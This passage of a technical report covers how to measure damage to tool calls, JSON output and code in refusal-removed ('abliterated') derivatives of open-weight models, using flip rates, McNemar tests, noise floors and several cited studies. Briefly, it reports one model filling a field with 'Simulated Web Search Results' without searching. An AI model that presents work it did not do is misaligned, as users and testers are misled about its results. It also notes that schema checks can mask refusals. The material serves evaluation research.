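Much production software corrects a model's output before using it. It may close a missing brace, remove a code fence or turn the text `"20"` into the number 20. If the output is still invalid, the software may send the model the error message and ask it to try again.

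Retries can remove most of a large difference in validity between two models. If a model produces a valid call with probability v on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid call in three attempts is 1 − (1 − v)³. An original model with v = 0.9 then reaches 99.9% and a derivative with v = 0.7 reaches 97.3%, so a gap of 20 points on the first attempt shrinks to 2.6 points.

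The derivative still makes about a quarter more calls to the model, averaging 1.39 attempts per request compared with 1.11 for the original. In practice the attempts aren't independent. An error message can improve the next attempt, while a consistent error, such as adding a field that the schema doesn't contain, may recur on every retry.

Constrained decoding hides errors earlier, while the model is still generating its output. The serving software compiles the schema into a set of states, each with a list of tokens that may come next. At each step, it sets the score of every token not on the current state's list to minus infinity, so the sampler can't pick it.

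Suppose the model has written `"p": ` and the chance of heads comes next. It puts 70% of its probability on a quotation mark, which would begin the string `"60%"`, and 20% on the digit 0. The schema requires a number, so the software blocks the quotation mark and the digit becomes the most likely choice. The finished call always satisfies the schema, though the model would have broken it about 70% of the time without enforcement.

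Enforcing a schema can also hide refusals. A model that must fill in a JSON object can't decline in ordinary prose, but it may put "I can't help with that" in a text field or leave every list empty. A scorer that checks only the schema would count either as valid.

### When an enforced schema blocks tool calls

Developers often want an agent to look something up with a tool and then return its findings as a JSON object. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) found that enforcing a schema for the final answer can stop open-weight models from calling tools at all.

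Li and colleagues asked six open-weight models and one closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, to research a company that wanted to buy LED lights. Each model had a web-search tool and a knowledge base. They ran the same prompt with tools alone, with tools and an enforced schema, and with the schema alone.

With tools alone, every model called a tool in every run. With tools and the schema together, the open-weight models never called a tool, while GPT-5.4-mini still called one every time. With the schema alone, every model produced valid JSON in every run, except for one model that did so in 80% of runs on one of its two serving programs.

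The main comparison used one prompt and five runs per condition, so each model's drop from 100% to 0% is a drop from five runs out of five to none. Li and colleagues ran more than 200 further queries on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, covering ten company profiles and eight markets, and got no tool calls with the schema on. The result did not change when they required a call through the server's settings, shrank the schema to between one and three fields, or trained the model further on up to 6,000 examples.

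They traced the cause in SGLang, a serving program. Qwen models open a tool call with a marker that begins with an angle bracket, but a JSON object has to begin with a brace, so SGLang blocks the marker before the model can start a call. (A JSON string can contain an angle bracket, but there it is part of the answer, not the start of a tool call.) Further training didn't help because it changes the scores the model produces, and SGLang applies the block after the model has produced them.

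The trace is convincing for Qwen. The same explanation is likely for models with other tool-call formats, but the evidence is less direct. SGLang and vLLM both used the same component, xgrammar, to enforce the schema, so their matching results don't imply that the model itself plays a part, though Li and colleagues take them as a sign that it does.

Some of the resulting answers would pass a schema check while being useless or misleading. GPT-OSS-20B returned empty lists, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results" without searching. A tester who saw that from a derivative could easily conclude, wrongly, that removing refusals had made it dishonest. If the tester ran both the original and the derivative with the schema on, neither would call a tool, and the tester might also wrongly report that removing refusals had done no harm to tool calls.

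Li and colleagues fixed the problem by splitting the job into two steps. The model first uses its tools without a schema, then writes its answer under the schema with the tools switched off. Tool use returned to 100% and all the JSON was valid, but the method requires at least one extra call to the model.

### What to report

Testers should report three results separately for each model. First-attempt validity is the share of calls that satisfy the schema with enforcement, repairs and retries off. It is the best of the three for detecting damage to the model's own formatting. Validity after repair is the share that a user's software would finally accept, and it means little unless the tester states which repairs and how many retries were allowed. Task success is the share of requests that ended with the right result, judged from the final state or a known answer.

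Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, that keeps similar records. It counts first-attempt success separately from success after a correction, and checks the final state before a language model judges anything else. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 401 of 420 results, and it failed the other 19, which the experts had passed. These figures come from the benchmark's own developers, and they can't be compared directly with the 80% agreement found on BFCL because the tasks and models were different.

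If a derivative's first-attempt validity falls but its other two scores don't, the main harm to users is extra time and computing. If its validity is unchanged but its task success falls, the problem is in the content of its calls or in how it uses the results, and a better parser won't help.

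## What a flip rate counts, and how to find the failure rate behind it

Testers and publishers often summarize a comparison between an original model and its derivative as one figure, such as "a flip rate of 15%". This means that something changed on 15% of the items. It doesn't mean that the derivative failed 15% of them, or that its failure rate rose by 15 points. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what changed and whether the change did any harm.

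### Three meanings of "flip rate"

People use "flip rate" for three different measurements. The first is the share of requests on which the derivative's output differs from the original's. The second is how often a single model's answer changes when a researcher asks it the same question several times. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) uses the term in this second sense for the Warsaw Stock Exchange test mentioned earlier, in which the rate was 5 to 9% for both originals and derivatives.

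"Flip rate" can also mean the share of refusals that became answers. A publisher who reports a 95% flip rate in this sense is claiming success at removing refusals, and the figure does not measure tool calls. Fafuła checked refusals separately, on six sensitive prompts. The original models refused all or nearly all of them, and the derivatives refused at most 17%.

From here on, *flip* means that the modified model's output differs from the original model's, because only that comparison measures technical behaviour before and after refusal removal. A flip doesn't show which output is right.

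### Sorting 30 flips

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmless requests to both models, and each request needs one tool call. After parsing, the calls are identical on 170 requests and differ on 30, a flip rate of 15%. Scoring both calls against the answer key splits the 30 into four groups:

| Original's call → derivative's call | Requests | Effect on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct → different but also correct | 12 | None |
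| Correct → wrong (harmful flip) | 8 | 8 more |
| Wrong → correct (beneficial flip) | 5 | 5 fewer |
| Wrong → wrong in a different way | 5 | None |

Among the 12, the original might have written "Paris" as the city and the derivative "Paris, France", with the same weather coming back.

The original failed on 20 of the 200 requests. The derivative fails on 20 + 8 − 5 = 23, so the failure rate rises from 10% to 11.5%. The flip rate is 15%, but the rise in failures is 1.5 points. A paired table accounts for every request:

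| | Derivative correct | Derivative wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 172 | 8 | 180 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 177 | 23 | 200 |

The flip rate alone doesn't determine the derivative's failure rate. If all 30 flips had gone from correct to wrong, the derivative would fail on 50 requests, or 25%. If 20 of them had corrected all the original's mistakes and the other 10 had been harmless, it would fail on none.

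The failure rate can't change by more percentage points than the flip rate, though, because identical calls should get identical scores. A flip rate of 1% would be reassuring about those 200 requests even if every flip were harmful.

Two testers could publish different flip rates from the same 200 pairs of calls. Counting every difference gives 15%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counts only changes between correct and wrong, which gives 13 requests here, or 6.5%. Adding changes from one wrong call to another gives 9%. A tester who compared raw text instead of parsed calls would also count reordered arguments and extra spaces, and could get a rate well above 15%.

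### Whether 8 against 5 is evidence of damage

A rise from 20 failures to 23 could easily be luck. The exact McNemar test, a standard check for paired results, ignores the 187 requests on which both models were right or both were wrong, because those can't show which model is better. That leaves 13. If the models were equally accurate, each of the 13 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test works out how often 13 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 5, in either direction:

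p = 2 × (1287 + 715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8192 ≈ 0.58

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of sequences that give 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 or 13 heads, and 8,192 is the total number of possible sequences. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would turn up more than half the time. With 13 changes, the split would have to be at least 11 to 2 for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

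A high p doesn't show that the derivative is undamaged. The standard error of the change is √(8 + 5 − 3²/200) / 200, or about 1.8 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −2 to +5 points. The sample therefore can't rule out a rise of 5 points, which would mean 50% more failures than the original has. If the true rise is 1.5 points, a tester would need about 2,300 requests for an 80% chance of detecting it.

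A publisher who wants to claim that nothing has changed has to do more than fail to find a difference. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends naming a margin in advance, meaning the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then testing whether the true difference is smaller. For a margin m, and a share d of requests that changed between correct and wrong, Singh's formula for the number of requests is:

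n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

In the example, d is 13/200, or 0.065, so a margin of 2 points takes about 1,005 requests, five times the sample. That many requests gives an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 2 points and, separately, an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 2 points, but a claim of equivalence needs both. If the models are equally accurate, both tests succeed only about 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 1,400 requests. If the derivative really fails 1.5 points more often, it takes around 16,000 requests, because the test then has to distinguish 1.5 points from 2.

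Counting refusals as technical failures can hide evidence of damage. Suppose the 5 beneficial flips were all requests that the original refused and the derivative answered correctly. On the 195 requests that both models answered, the derivative lost 8 calls and gained none, so the failure rate rose from 7.7% to 11.8%. McNemar's test on 8 against 0 gives p of about 0.008, which is fairly strong evidence of damage.

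*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) applies the same kind of test to real tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights unchanged. The model was supposed to call a tool that runs tests on code, but on 23 of 100 programming problems it instead called the function that the problem had asked for. A more detailed schema corrected 6 of these calls and broke 5 that had been right, leaving 22 wrong (p = 1.0). In a separate comparison, strict schema enforcement corrected all 22 wrong calls and broke none (p < 0.000001).

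McNemar's test also assumes that the requests are independent. Two hundred requests made by swapping city names in ten templates carry less information than two hundred independent requests, so the p-value will be too small.

### Flips with unchanged weights

Some of the 30 flips may have nothing to do with removing refusals. A tester can estimate how many by running the original model twice on the same requests and measuring the flip rate between the two runs, which is the noise floor.

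The floor can be above zero even at temperature 0. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different scores. The order can depend on which other requests the server is handling. A small difference in scores can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and one changed token can alter the rest of a long output.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured these effects on two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose an option from a fixed list instead of writing text. The ranges below cover both models, on the same 2,400 decisions:

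| What changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM | 0 to 22 |
| Serving program | 6 to 16 |
| Requests processed at once (1 or 8) | 8 to 15 |
| Low-level code for one type of layer | 10 to 14 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 21 to 51 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 84 to 139 |

With the weights unchanged, at most 0.92% of decisions flipped. Tool calls are probably noisier, because the model writes dozens of tokens instead of picking one option. In Abliterlitics' repeat run, described earlier, 3.5% of verdicts changed at temperature 0.

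One rerun may not be enough to measure the floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the same 4-bit build three times. Two of the runs differed from each other on 4 decisions, but each differed from the third on 22. The floor also varied between the two models and between formats, so the original and the derivative each need their own repeats.

Subtracting the floor from the flip rate doesn't reliably measure the edit's effect, because flips from different causes can't simply be added together. If a second run of the original differs on 5% of calls, the edit isn't necessarily responsible for exactly 10 of the 15 points. Suppose that on 20 requests the original is almost equally likely to make a right call or a wrong one. Two runs will then differ on about 10 of those requests. Now suppose that after the edit, the derivative always makes the wrong call on them. It will also differ from one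 run of the original on about 10. Subtraction gives about zero, although the derivative fails on all 20 requests and the original on only about half of them.

Flip counts from separate changes can't simply be added either. For Blagojevich and Sunderland's smaller model, moving to vLLM changed 8 decisions and compressing the model to 8 bits within vLLM changed 51. Doing both changed 47, not 59. Subtracting the 8 from the 47 would attribute 39 flips to compression, 12 fewer than the direct measurement. Similarly, restarting the 4-bit build changed which near-ties flipped but hardly changed how many. Its three runs differed from the uncompressed model on 137, 139 and 137 decisions.

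The change in failure rate is easier to separate from noise. A rerun of the same model is as likely to gain correct answers as to lose them, so noise makes the measured change less precise but doesn't bias it. A tester can therefore run each model several times and compare the average failure rates. Repeated runs of one request aren't independent of each other, so the comparison should use one average per request for each model.

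Repeats also help identify which items really changed. In *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), an agent that answers questions by searching documents ran twice on each of two document collections. On 40 of 400 questions, the two runs gave the same answer within each collection but a different answer between collections. Those 40 accounted for nearly all the measured change, 10.00 of 10.25 points. On 35 of them, none of the four answers matched the answer key, so the change could not affect the accuracy score. A tester can apply the same rule to an original model and its derivative by running each twice, though this won't reveal flips caused by the scorer.

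### Gains and losses in compressed models

This meaning of "flip" comes from research on quantization, not refusal removal. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft Research compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with quantized copies. Accuracy typically changed by at most about 2%, while 5% or more of the answers flipped between correct and wrong. On the GSM8K maths problems, 12 to 30% of answers flipped for two of the methods. Only one 8-bit method left the answers almost unchanged.

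Gains and losses came out roughly equal, even though any change to a correct answer on a four-option question makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's top two options. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the largest Llama 2 had an average gap of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

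Gains and losses may balance less well on tool calls. If the original model gets 90% of its calls right, nine calls could become wrong for each one that could become right, and there are many more ways to get a call wrong than there are wrong options on an exam question. In the worked example, the derivative got 8 of the original's 180 correct calls wrong, or 4.4%. To break even, it would have had to correct 8 of the original's 20 wrong calls, or 40%.

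In 2026, Singh confirmed the 2024 finding on a larger scale, using 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original, each on one task. The median share of items that changed between correct and wrong was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two models had exactly equal scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme of these, 34 of 198 questions went from correct to wrong and 34 from wrong to correct. The data are results that people chose to publish, mostly for models from 2023, so the medians may not describe current compression methods.

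The flip rate also depends heavily on the test items. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, rounded a small decision model's weights to 4 bits. This changed 4.3% of its decisions on items like those in its training data, but 21.4% on 800 questions from public benchmarks, where it was often unsure. Noise can't explain the changes, since rerunning the original model changed none of 2,294 decisions. Of the 171 changes on the public questions, 52 turned a right answer into a wrong one, 48 turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 71 replaced one wrong answer with another.

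*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found that flips in reward models, which score other models' answers, were also concentrated on uncertain items. At least 88.9% of flips occurred in comparisons where the uncompressed model preferred one answer by less than twice the typical error from compression. A derivative could likewise match its original on easy single tool calls and differ a good deal on ambiguous ones.

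None of these studies tested refusal removal, so the balance they found between gains and losses may not carry over to it. Rounding errors act much like random noise, which helps gains and losses cancel. Suppressing a refusal direction shifts activations consistently, so it could produce mostly gains or mostly losses.

### Harm behind an unchanged score

Flips also matter when the score has barely moved, because a user who relied on an answer that is now wrong isn't helped by corrections to other answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland ran a 4-bit copy of their larger model on 31,275 questions, and it got only six fewer right than the uncompressed model. But 436 answers had gone from correct to wrong, 430 from wrong to correct, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

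This is worse for tool calls, because people build software around the calls that work. Suppose a small firm runs the same 8 requests every night, and they are the 8 with harmful flips in the worked example. Its failure rate goes from 0 to 100%, while the average over all 200 requests rises by 1.5 points. The firm may gain nothing from the 5 corrected calls, since it had no reason to depend on calls that failed.

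Totals for tool use can mislead in the same way. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) points out that a model may call tools equally often under several wordings of a prompt, but on different items. Similarly, a derivative and its original may both call a tool on 60% of requests without calling it on the same requests.

So a list of the harmful flips is worth publishing alongside the totals. Before describing any of them as a lost ability, the tester should rerun those requests several times on both models. The derivative will pass some of them on its next attempt. The original will probably fail some too, because requests that the original passed and the derivative failed include some that the original passed by luck.

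Publishers of compressed models rarely make such checks possible. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as its original. In no case had the publisher set a margin in advance or released item-by-item outputs for the tests behind the claim.

### Paired results for derivatives

No one appears to have published a flip rate for a derivative's tool calls. Young gives derivatives' scores on exams, maths, instruction-following and code, with the net change from each original in percentage points. A net change of zero on HumanEval, a code test with 164 problems, could mean that nothing changed, or that ten solutions broke and ten others started working.

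The closest published result is about truthfulness. *What Abliteration Actually Costs and Why KL Won't Tell You*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, compares original models with their abliterated copies on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The abliterated copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model made a false statement on 30.6% of the questions, up from 18.6% for the original. Answers changed from truthful to false on 115 questions and from false to truthful on 20, so the flip rate was 17.1% and 85% of the flips were harmful. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

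The evidence is weak in other ways. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written or edited with language models. Language models judged the answers, and their judgments didn't always match human labels. Each derivative came from a single abliteration run, and results varied between models. False statements rose from 42.2% to 47.7% for a Llama model but didn't rise for a Gemma model.

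Even so, the Qwen result is a reason not to assume that gains and losses will cancel after refusal removal, as they nearly do after compression. The Qwen copy also invented a composer for a tune, which resembles inventing a missing argument for a tool call, though nobody has shown that models that do one are more likely to do the other.

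## Measured results on tool calls and JSON output

The fullest published comparison of structured output from original models and their derivatives is a July 2026 draft by Fafuła, an independent researcher. In it, two original models and their abliterated copies forecast whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Every answer had to be a JSON object. No model called a tool, and the evidence on tool calls is much more limited.

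### The Warsaw Stock Exchange study

Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund in which language models act as the staff. Analysts write briefs on a company, experts debate whether its shares will rise, and a "Research Director" then decides. For the study, Fafuła saved the briefs and debates and regenerated only the director's decision, so the original and the derivative received the same prompt.

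The originals were Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and both derivatives came from one publisher, huihui-ai. Each model judged 60 companies in each of 18 weeks and did so five times, which makes 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all. The four models ran at 16-bit precision on the same serving software with the same sampling settings. A decision looks like this (the real ones are in Polish, and these values are invented):

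```json
{"stance": "bull",
 "time_horizon": "1w",
 "thesis": "Quarterly sales beat expectations.",
 "key_risks": ["Rising copper costs", "A stronger zloty"],
 "confession": "The good news may already be in the price.",
 "reversal_trigger": "A close below 120 zloty",
 "confidence": 0.62,
 "p_wrong": 0.4}
```

The stance is "bull" for up or "bear" for down. The confession is a one-sentence argument against the model's decision, and the reversal trigger is an event that would change that decision.

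The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so refusals can't be mistaken for formatting failures in these results, and the derivative's greater willingness to answer can't explain any difference between the models.

### Valid objects with different contents

All 21,600 outputs were valid JSON on the first attempt. The harness allowed retries for malformed JSON or out-of-range values, but none were needed. Each model produced its 5,400 outputs from only 1,080 distinct prompts. With no failures on those 1,080 prompts, each model's true failure rate on prompts of this kind is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

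Fafuła doesn't report whether the server enforced JSON syntax during generation. If it did, the perfect score is weak evidence about the models. The measures of content are more informative:

| | Gemma original | Gemma derivative | Qwen original | Qwen derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lists two to four risks, as asked | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Average number of risks | 3.11 | 2.98 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
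| Reversal trigger includes a price or level | 95% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

The Gemma derivative listed the wrong number of risks in about 160 objects, but none triggered a retry, so the harness evidently didn't check the count. If the schema had enforced the count, the derivative's validity rate would have been 97%.

The number of objects with a specific trigger fell by more, about 540. Some of those objects may still be good answers, since a trigger such as "the regulator blocks the merger" is a concrete event without a price. But a program that reads a price from the field to set an alert would find no price in 15% of the derivative's objects, compared with 5% of the original's.

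Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Even if each of the 1,080 prompts counts only once, the standard errors are about 0.5 points for the number of risks and 1.3 points for the triggers, although forecasts made in the same week aren't fully independent. Qwen's derivative matched its original on every measure in the table, so abliteration doesn't always cause the losses seen in Gemma.

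### Changed forecasts

The decisions themselves moved in both families. The table gives the derivative's change from its original, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Up-calls | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |
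| Decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |

The rise in up-calls is the strongest of these findings, because Fafuła registered the prediction before collecting the data. The rise appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family, among both large and medium-sized companies. A registered prediction about low confidence failed, because hardly any decisions in any of the four models fell below the chosen threshold. Fafuła compiled the list of uncertainty words after the run, so the result based on that list is exploratory.

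None of these changes is a failure in the sense used so far, because there was no correct answer to judge them against. Fafuła chose weekly share movements because they are close to a coin toss. Each forecast did eventually prove right or wrong, but no model showed any skill at predicting the market, so we can't tell from the outcomes which model judged the evidence better.

The index of large companies gained 15.4% over the period, which favors any model that predicts rises more often. On those companies, the abliterated Gemma earned an average of 0.57% in rising weeks and lost an average of 0.61% in falling ones, while the original stayed near zero in both. Scoring only the rising weeks would have made abliteration appear to improve the model's forecasts.

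The rising market doesn't explain the extra predictions of a rise, since both models in each pair received the same evidence. The gap also appeared in falling weeks, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

A changed decision can still matter to whoever runs the software. A program that bought whenever the model predicted "up" would make about 12 more purchases per 100 decisions after switching to Gemma's derivative. A program that ignored decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less would discard 30% of them after the switch, up from 16%, even though every object it received was valid.

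### Comparing the shift with noise

The study's flip rate measures how often a model's five repeated forecasts for the same company and week disagreed. It was 5 to 9% across all four models. The derivatives were no less consistent than the originals, even though both used fewer words of doubt and Gemma's derivative reported lower confidence.

That rate includes every case where at least one of the five forecasts differs, so it is higher than the noise floor between two single runs. Two forecasts picked at random disagree 40% of the time if the five split four to one, and 60% of the time if they split three to two. The noise floor was therefore between 2% (5% × 0.4) and 5.4% (9% × 0.6).

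Up-calls rose by 12.2 points from Gemma to its derivative, so at least 12.2% of forecasts must differ between one run of each. The minimum for Qwen is 7.4%. Both are above the noise floor, and the actual flip rates could be much higher, because changes from up to down cancel changes from down to up in the totals. Fafuła has published all 21,600 decisions, so anyone can calculate the exact rates.

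### Two faults that looked like findings

Fafuła caught two errors that would have produced false results. The first was that Gemma's derivative came with an older chat template, which wrapped the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in list brackets and turned its line breaks into visible `\n` characters. Fafuła found this by checking the rendered prompts token by token, then discarded the run and collected all 5,400 decisions again with the original model's template. Qwen's derivative also had a different template file, but that file produced identical prompts.

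The other error was in a pilot study, which used 4-bit copies of an original model and a derivative, each compressed with a different program. The derivative gave fewer low-confidence answers, which seemed to show that abliteration reduces doubt. In the 16-bit models, the result for Gemma was the reverse. Forecasts in the pilot were also far less stable, with a flip rate of 45% over five samples. The mismatched compression may not be the only cause, because the pilot pair also had a patched template and an altered component.

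Fafuła concludes that such faults are the norm in studies of community-made copies. Two cases from one project are weak evidence for this, but half of the Gemma copies that Abliterlitics examined also had broken configuration files.

### How far the study reaches

The study covers the first three of the seven levels of a tool call: the model answers, the output parses and it fits a schema. No model had to choose a tool, copy an argument exactly or use a returned result. One person designed and analysed the study, which used one schema, one prompt and one sampling configuration. The original briefs are private, so other researchers can check the analysis but can't repeat the experiment.

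Both derivatives also came from the same publisher, huihui-ai. When Abliterlitics compared twelve copies of a smaller Gemma model, it called huihui-ai's "the most surgical edit". Other publishers' copies could differ more from their originals, in format as well as judgment.

Fafuła's Qwen model answers without reasoning first, and models that write out their reasoning may react differently. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suppressed the refusal direction in four reasoning models and found refusal harder to separate from general ability than in ordinary chat models. The same kind of edit could therefore cause more side effects in a reasoning model.

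### Direct tests of tool calls

We found no results from BFCL or a similar tool-calling test that compare a model with a version altered to refuse less, whether by abliteration or by uncensored fine-tuning, though some may exist. The larger comparisons test other skills. Tool calls are not among Young's five capability tests or the 13 tasks in a comparison of 23 Gemma derivatives hosted on Hugging Face.

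The nearest thing to a direct test is a small one from April 2026. Kyle Hessling gave six tool prompts to Ornstein, an abliterated 27-billion-parameter model built on Qwen 3.5. It passed five:

- It called the weather tool for Tokyo.
- It chose a calculator from four tools and passed it the right sum.
- It wrote a database query for the five customers who had spent the most in 30 days.
- It filled in an email, with two people correctly listed as copied in.
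- It answered a question about a definition without calling any tool.

The sixth prompt described a trip that needed flights, a hotel and a weather forecast, but the model searched for flights and stopped. Hessling gave partial credit, arguing that this model's format allows one call per turn and that the test should have returned a result and let it continue. That argument is reasonable, and it means the result depends on the test harness as much as on the model.

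Six prompts are too few to support Hessling's conclusion that Ornstein shows none of the damage to tool calls that abliteration usually causes. Even a model that passed all six could have a true failure rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. Hessling also didn't run the model Ornstein was made from, and gives no figures for the damage that other derivatives supposedly suffer.

In a related test, Ornstein was asked to plan a trip as a list of tool calls in JSON and added the year 2024, which wasn't in the prompt. Hessling notes that Qwen 3.6 had made the same mistake. Without the original model for comparison, such an error could be mistaken for an effect of refusal removal.

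### Model cards that promise intact tool use

On the model card for *Qwen3-14B-Abliterated*, the page that accompanies the files, RootMonsteR describes capability damage as "within noise of base on agent/tool tasks". The card includes no results from such tasks, and RootMonsteR later writes that standard benchmarks "were not separately re-measured".

The card's main evidence for the claim is a small KL divergence, measured on ordinary instructions. It also notes that the edit left the chat template unchanged. The model therefore receives tool descriptions in a familiar format, but a model can read them correctly and still choose the wrong tool. The card rightly tells users to check the model on their own work.

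*Ornith-1.0-9B-Heretic (Decensored)* makes a similar claim, that tool calling remains "fully intact", and again cites only a KL divergence. The coding-agent test scores on its model card are for the original model. The edited model still refused 63 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 95 for the original. If its tool calls are unharmed, one reason may be that the edit changed so little.

These claims may well be true, but both publishers had the original and modified models. Running even a hundred tool requests through each would have been better evidence than the figures they chose.

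### Calling a tool when the model should hold back

The most plausible specific harm is that a derivative calls a tool when it should ask a question or answer in words. This could happen because a broad edit can weaken several kinds of refusal at once, as Joad and colleagues found. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts that differed only in the detail that should make a model hold back, and found that the directions for ambiguous questions, gaps in knowledge and unsafe requests partly overlap. An edit aimed at unsafe requests could therefore also affect how the model handles ambiguous questions and gaps in knowledge.

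Fafuła's study can't settle the matter, because its schema allowed only "up" or "down", so a model couldn't decline to forecast an outcome that was close to chance. In Hessling's test, only the question about a definition called for restraint, and Ornstein passed it. A student poster by Keluskar (2025) even reports that uncensored models made fewer of one kind of unrequested tool call, such as those that report wrongdoing to outsiders.

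Ordinary training also affects whether a model refrains from unnecessary tool calls. *Apertus 1.5* attributes a near doubling of its 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL's no-tool-needed items to adding tool descriptions to training conversations that never use the tools. But *OculusMind-ToolCall-8B*, a fine-tune meant to improve tool calling, became "less willing to decline a call" than the original model, although its makers weren't trying to remove refusals. An uncensored fine-tune could pick up the same habit if every training example with tool descriptions also includes a call.

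Unmodified models also call tools that don't exist. In *Gpt-oss:20b calling tools unasked*, a thread on the support forum of the hosting company Groq, a developer describes an app that asks OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write commands as hashtags in its replies. The developer had set up no tools, but the model tried to call one named `cmdoutput` with a hashtag command as its argument.

The idea could be properly tested mostly with existing material, by giving Liu and Han's 223 pairs of complete and incomplete requests to an original model and its derivative. If the derivative acted more often on the incomplete requests but not on the complete ones, it would have lost restraint. If it acted more often on both, it might only have become more willing to act in general. If the two models differed in whether they acted on a fifth of the incomplete requests, 223 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting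 a net change of about 8 percentage points.

Liu and Han's scoring rules mostly suit the purpose. They count a call to a function that the test has removed, even though the call can't run, because the model still attempted an action. They count only names on the test item's own tool list, to avoid mistaking prose for a call. Without that rule, "confirm you are already logged in" would register as a call to a function named `confirm`. The one gap is that the rule also excludes tools that a model makes up entirely, like `cmdoutput`, so a tester comparing derivatives would have to count those separately.

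## Measured results on code

Researchers have tested derivatives on code more thoroughly than on tool calls, mostly with short Python functions that a scorer can run. The largest set of results comes from Young, who made 42 abliterated copies of ten original models and ran the same five tests on the copies and the originals. The originals have between 4 and 32 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Mistral Small families. All the models ran at 16-bit precision with their own chat templates, and answered without reasoning first.

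Two of the five tests, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (500 basic problems), measure code. A problem at this level might ask for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The model gets one attempt, and the scorer runs the function against a set of test cases, so the code must work as well as have valid syntax. The other three tests are IFEval (541 requests with instructions a program can check, such as a minimum length), a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and a sample of 500 GSM8K problems.

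### Small average changes

The five-test average changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, depending on the copy. Some of that is chance. The standard error of a single score ranges from 0.7 to 3.9 points, and HumanEval is the noisiest test because each problem is worth 0.6 points. Averaging reduces the noise. In the worst case, where a model gets half of every test right, the standard error of its five-test average is:

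√(0.25/1000 + 0.25/500 + 0.25/541 + 0.25/164 + 0.25/500) / 5 ≈ 1.1 points

The difference between two such averages has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so a gain of 0.9 could easily be luck. The loss of 4.2 is 2.6 standard errors, but it is also the worst of 42 results. If the copies were independent, chance alone would produce a drop that large somewhere in the set about one time in six. However, both models in each pair answered the same questions, which usually makes the true standard error smaller than 1.6 points, so the loss is probably real, though small.

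Each copy also came from a single run of the editing software. Young repeated the run with a different random seed for the ten copies of the two smallest models. In all ten cases, the new copy refused a different share of harmful prompts than the first copy, with a median change of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. If code scores vary similarly, a second copy made by the same method could score noticeably higher or lower than the first.

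### Large losses on code

Only two of the 210 individual changes (42 copies on five tests) exceeded 8 points, and both were losses on MBPP. A copy of OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points, or 66 of the 500 problems, and a copy of Gemma-4-31B lost 8.4 points, or 42 problems. The standard error of a difference on 500 problems is at most 3.2 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the OLMo loss. The Gemma loss is less certain, given the 210 comparisons. No copy changed by more than 8 points on IFEval, the test closest to following a required output format.

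Young also made four extra copies as controls, and two of those did far worse. The Gemma-4-31B control lost 53.0 points on HumanEval, or 87 of the 164 problems. It also lost 33.6 points on MBPP, 10.4 on IFEval and 9.7 on MMLU-Pro. Its five-test average fell by 21.4 points, so its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, must have changed by less than a point, and a publisher who ran only that test would have missed the damage.

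The scores alone don't show whether these copies solved fewer problems or wrote working functions in a form that the scorer couldn't extract.

It would be natural to assume that the copies that refuse least have paid for it with the most damage. Young's results don't fit that pattern:

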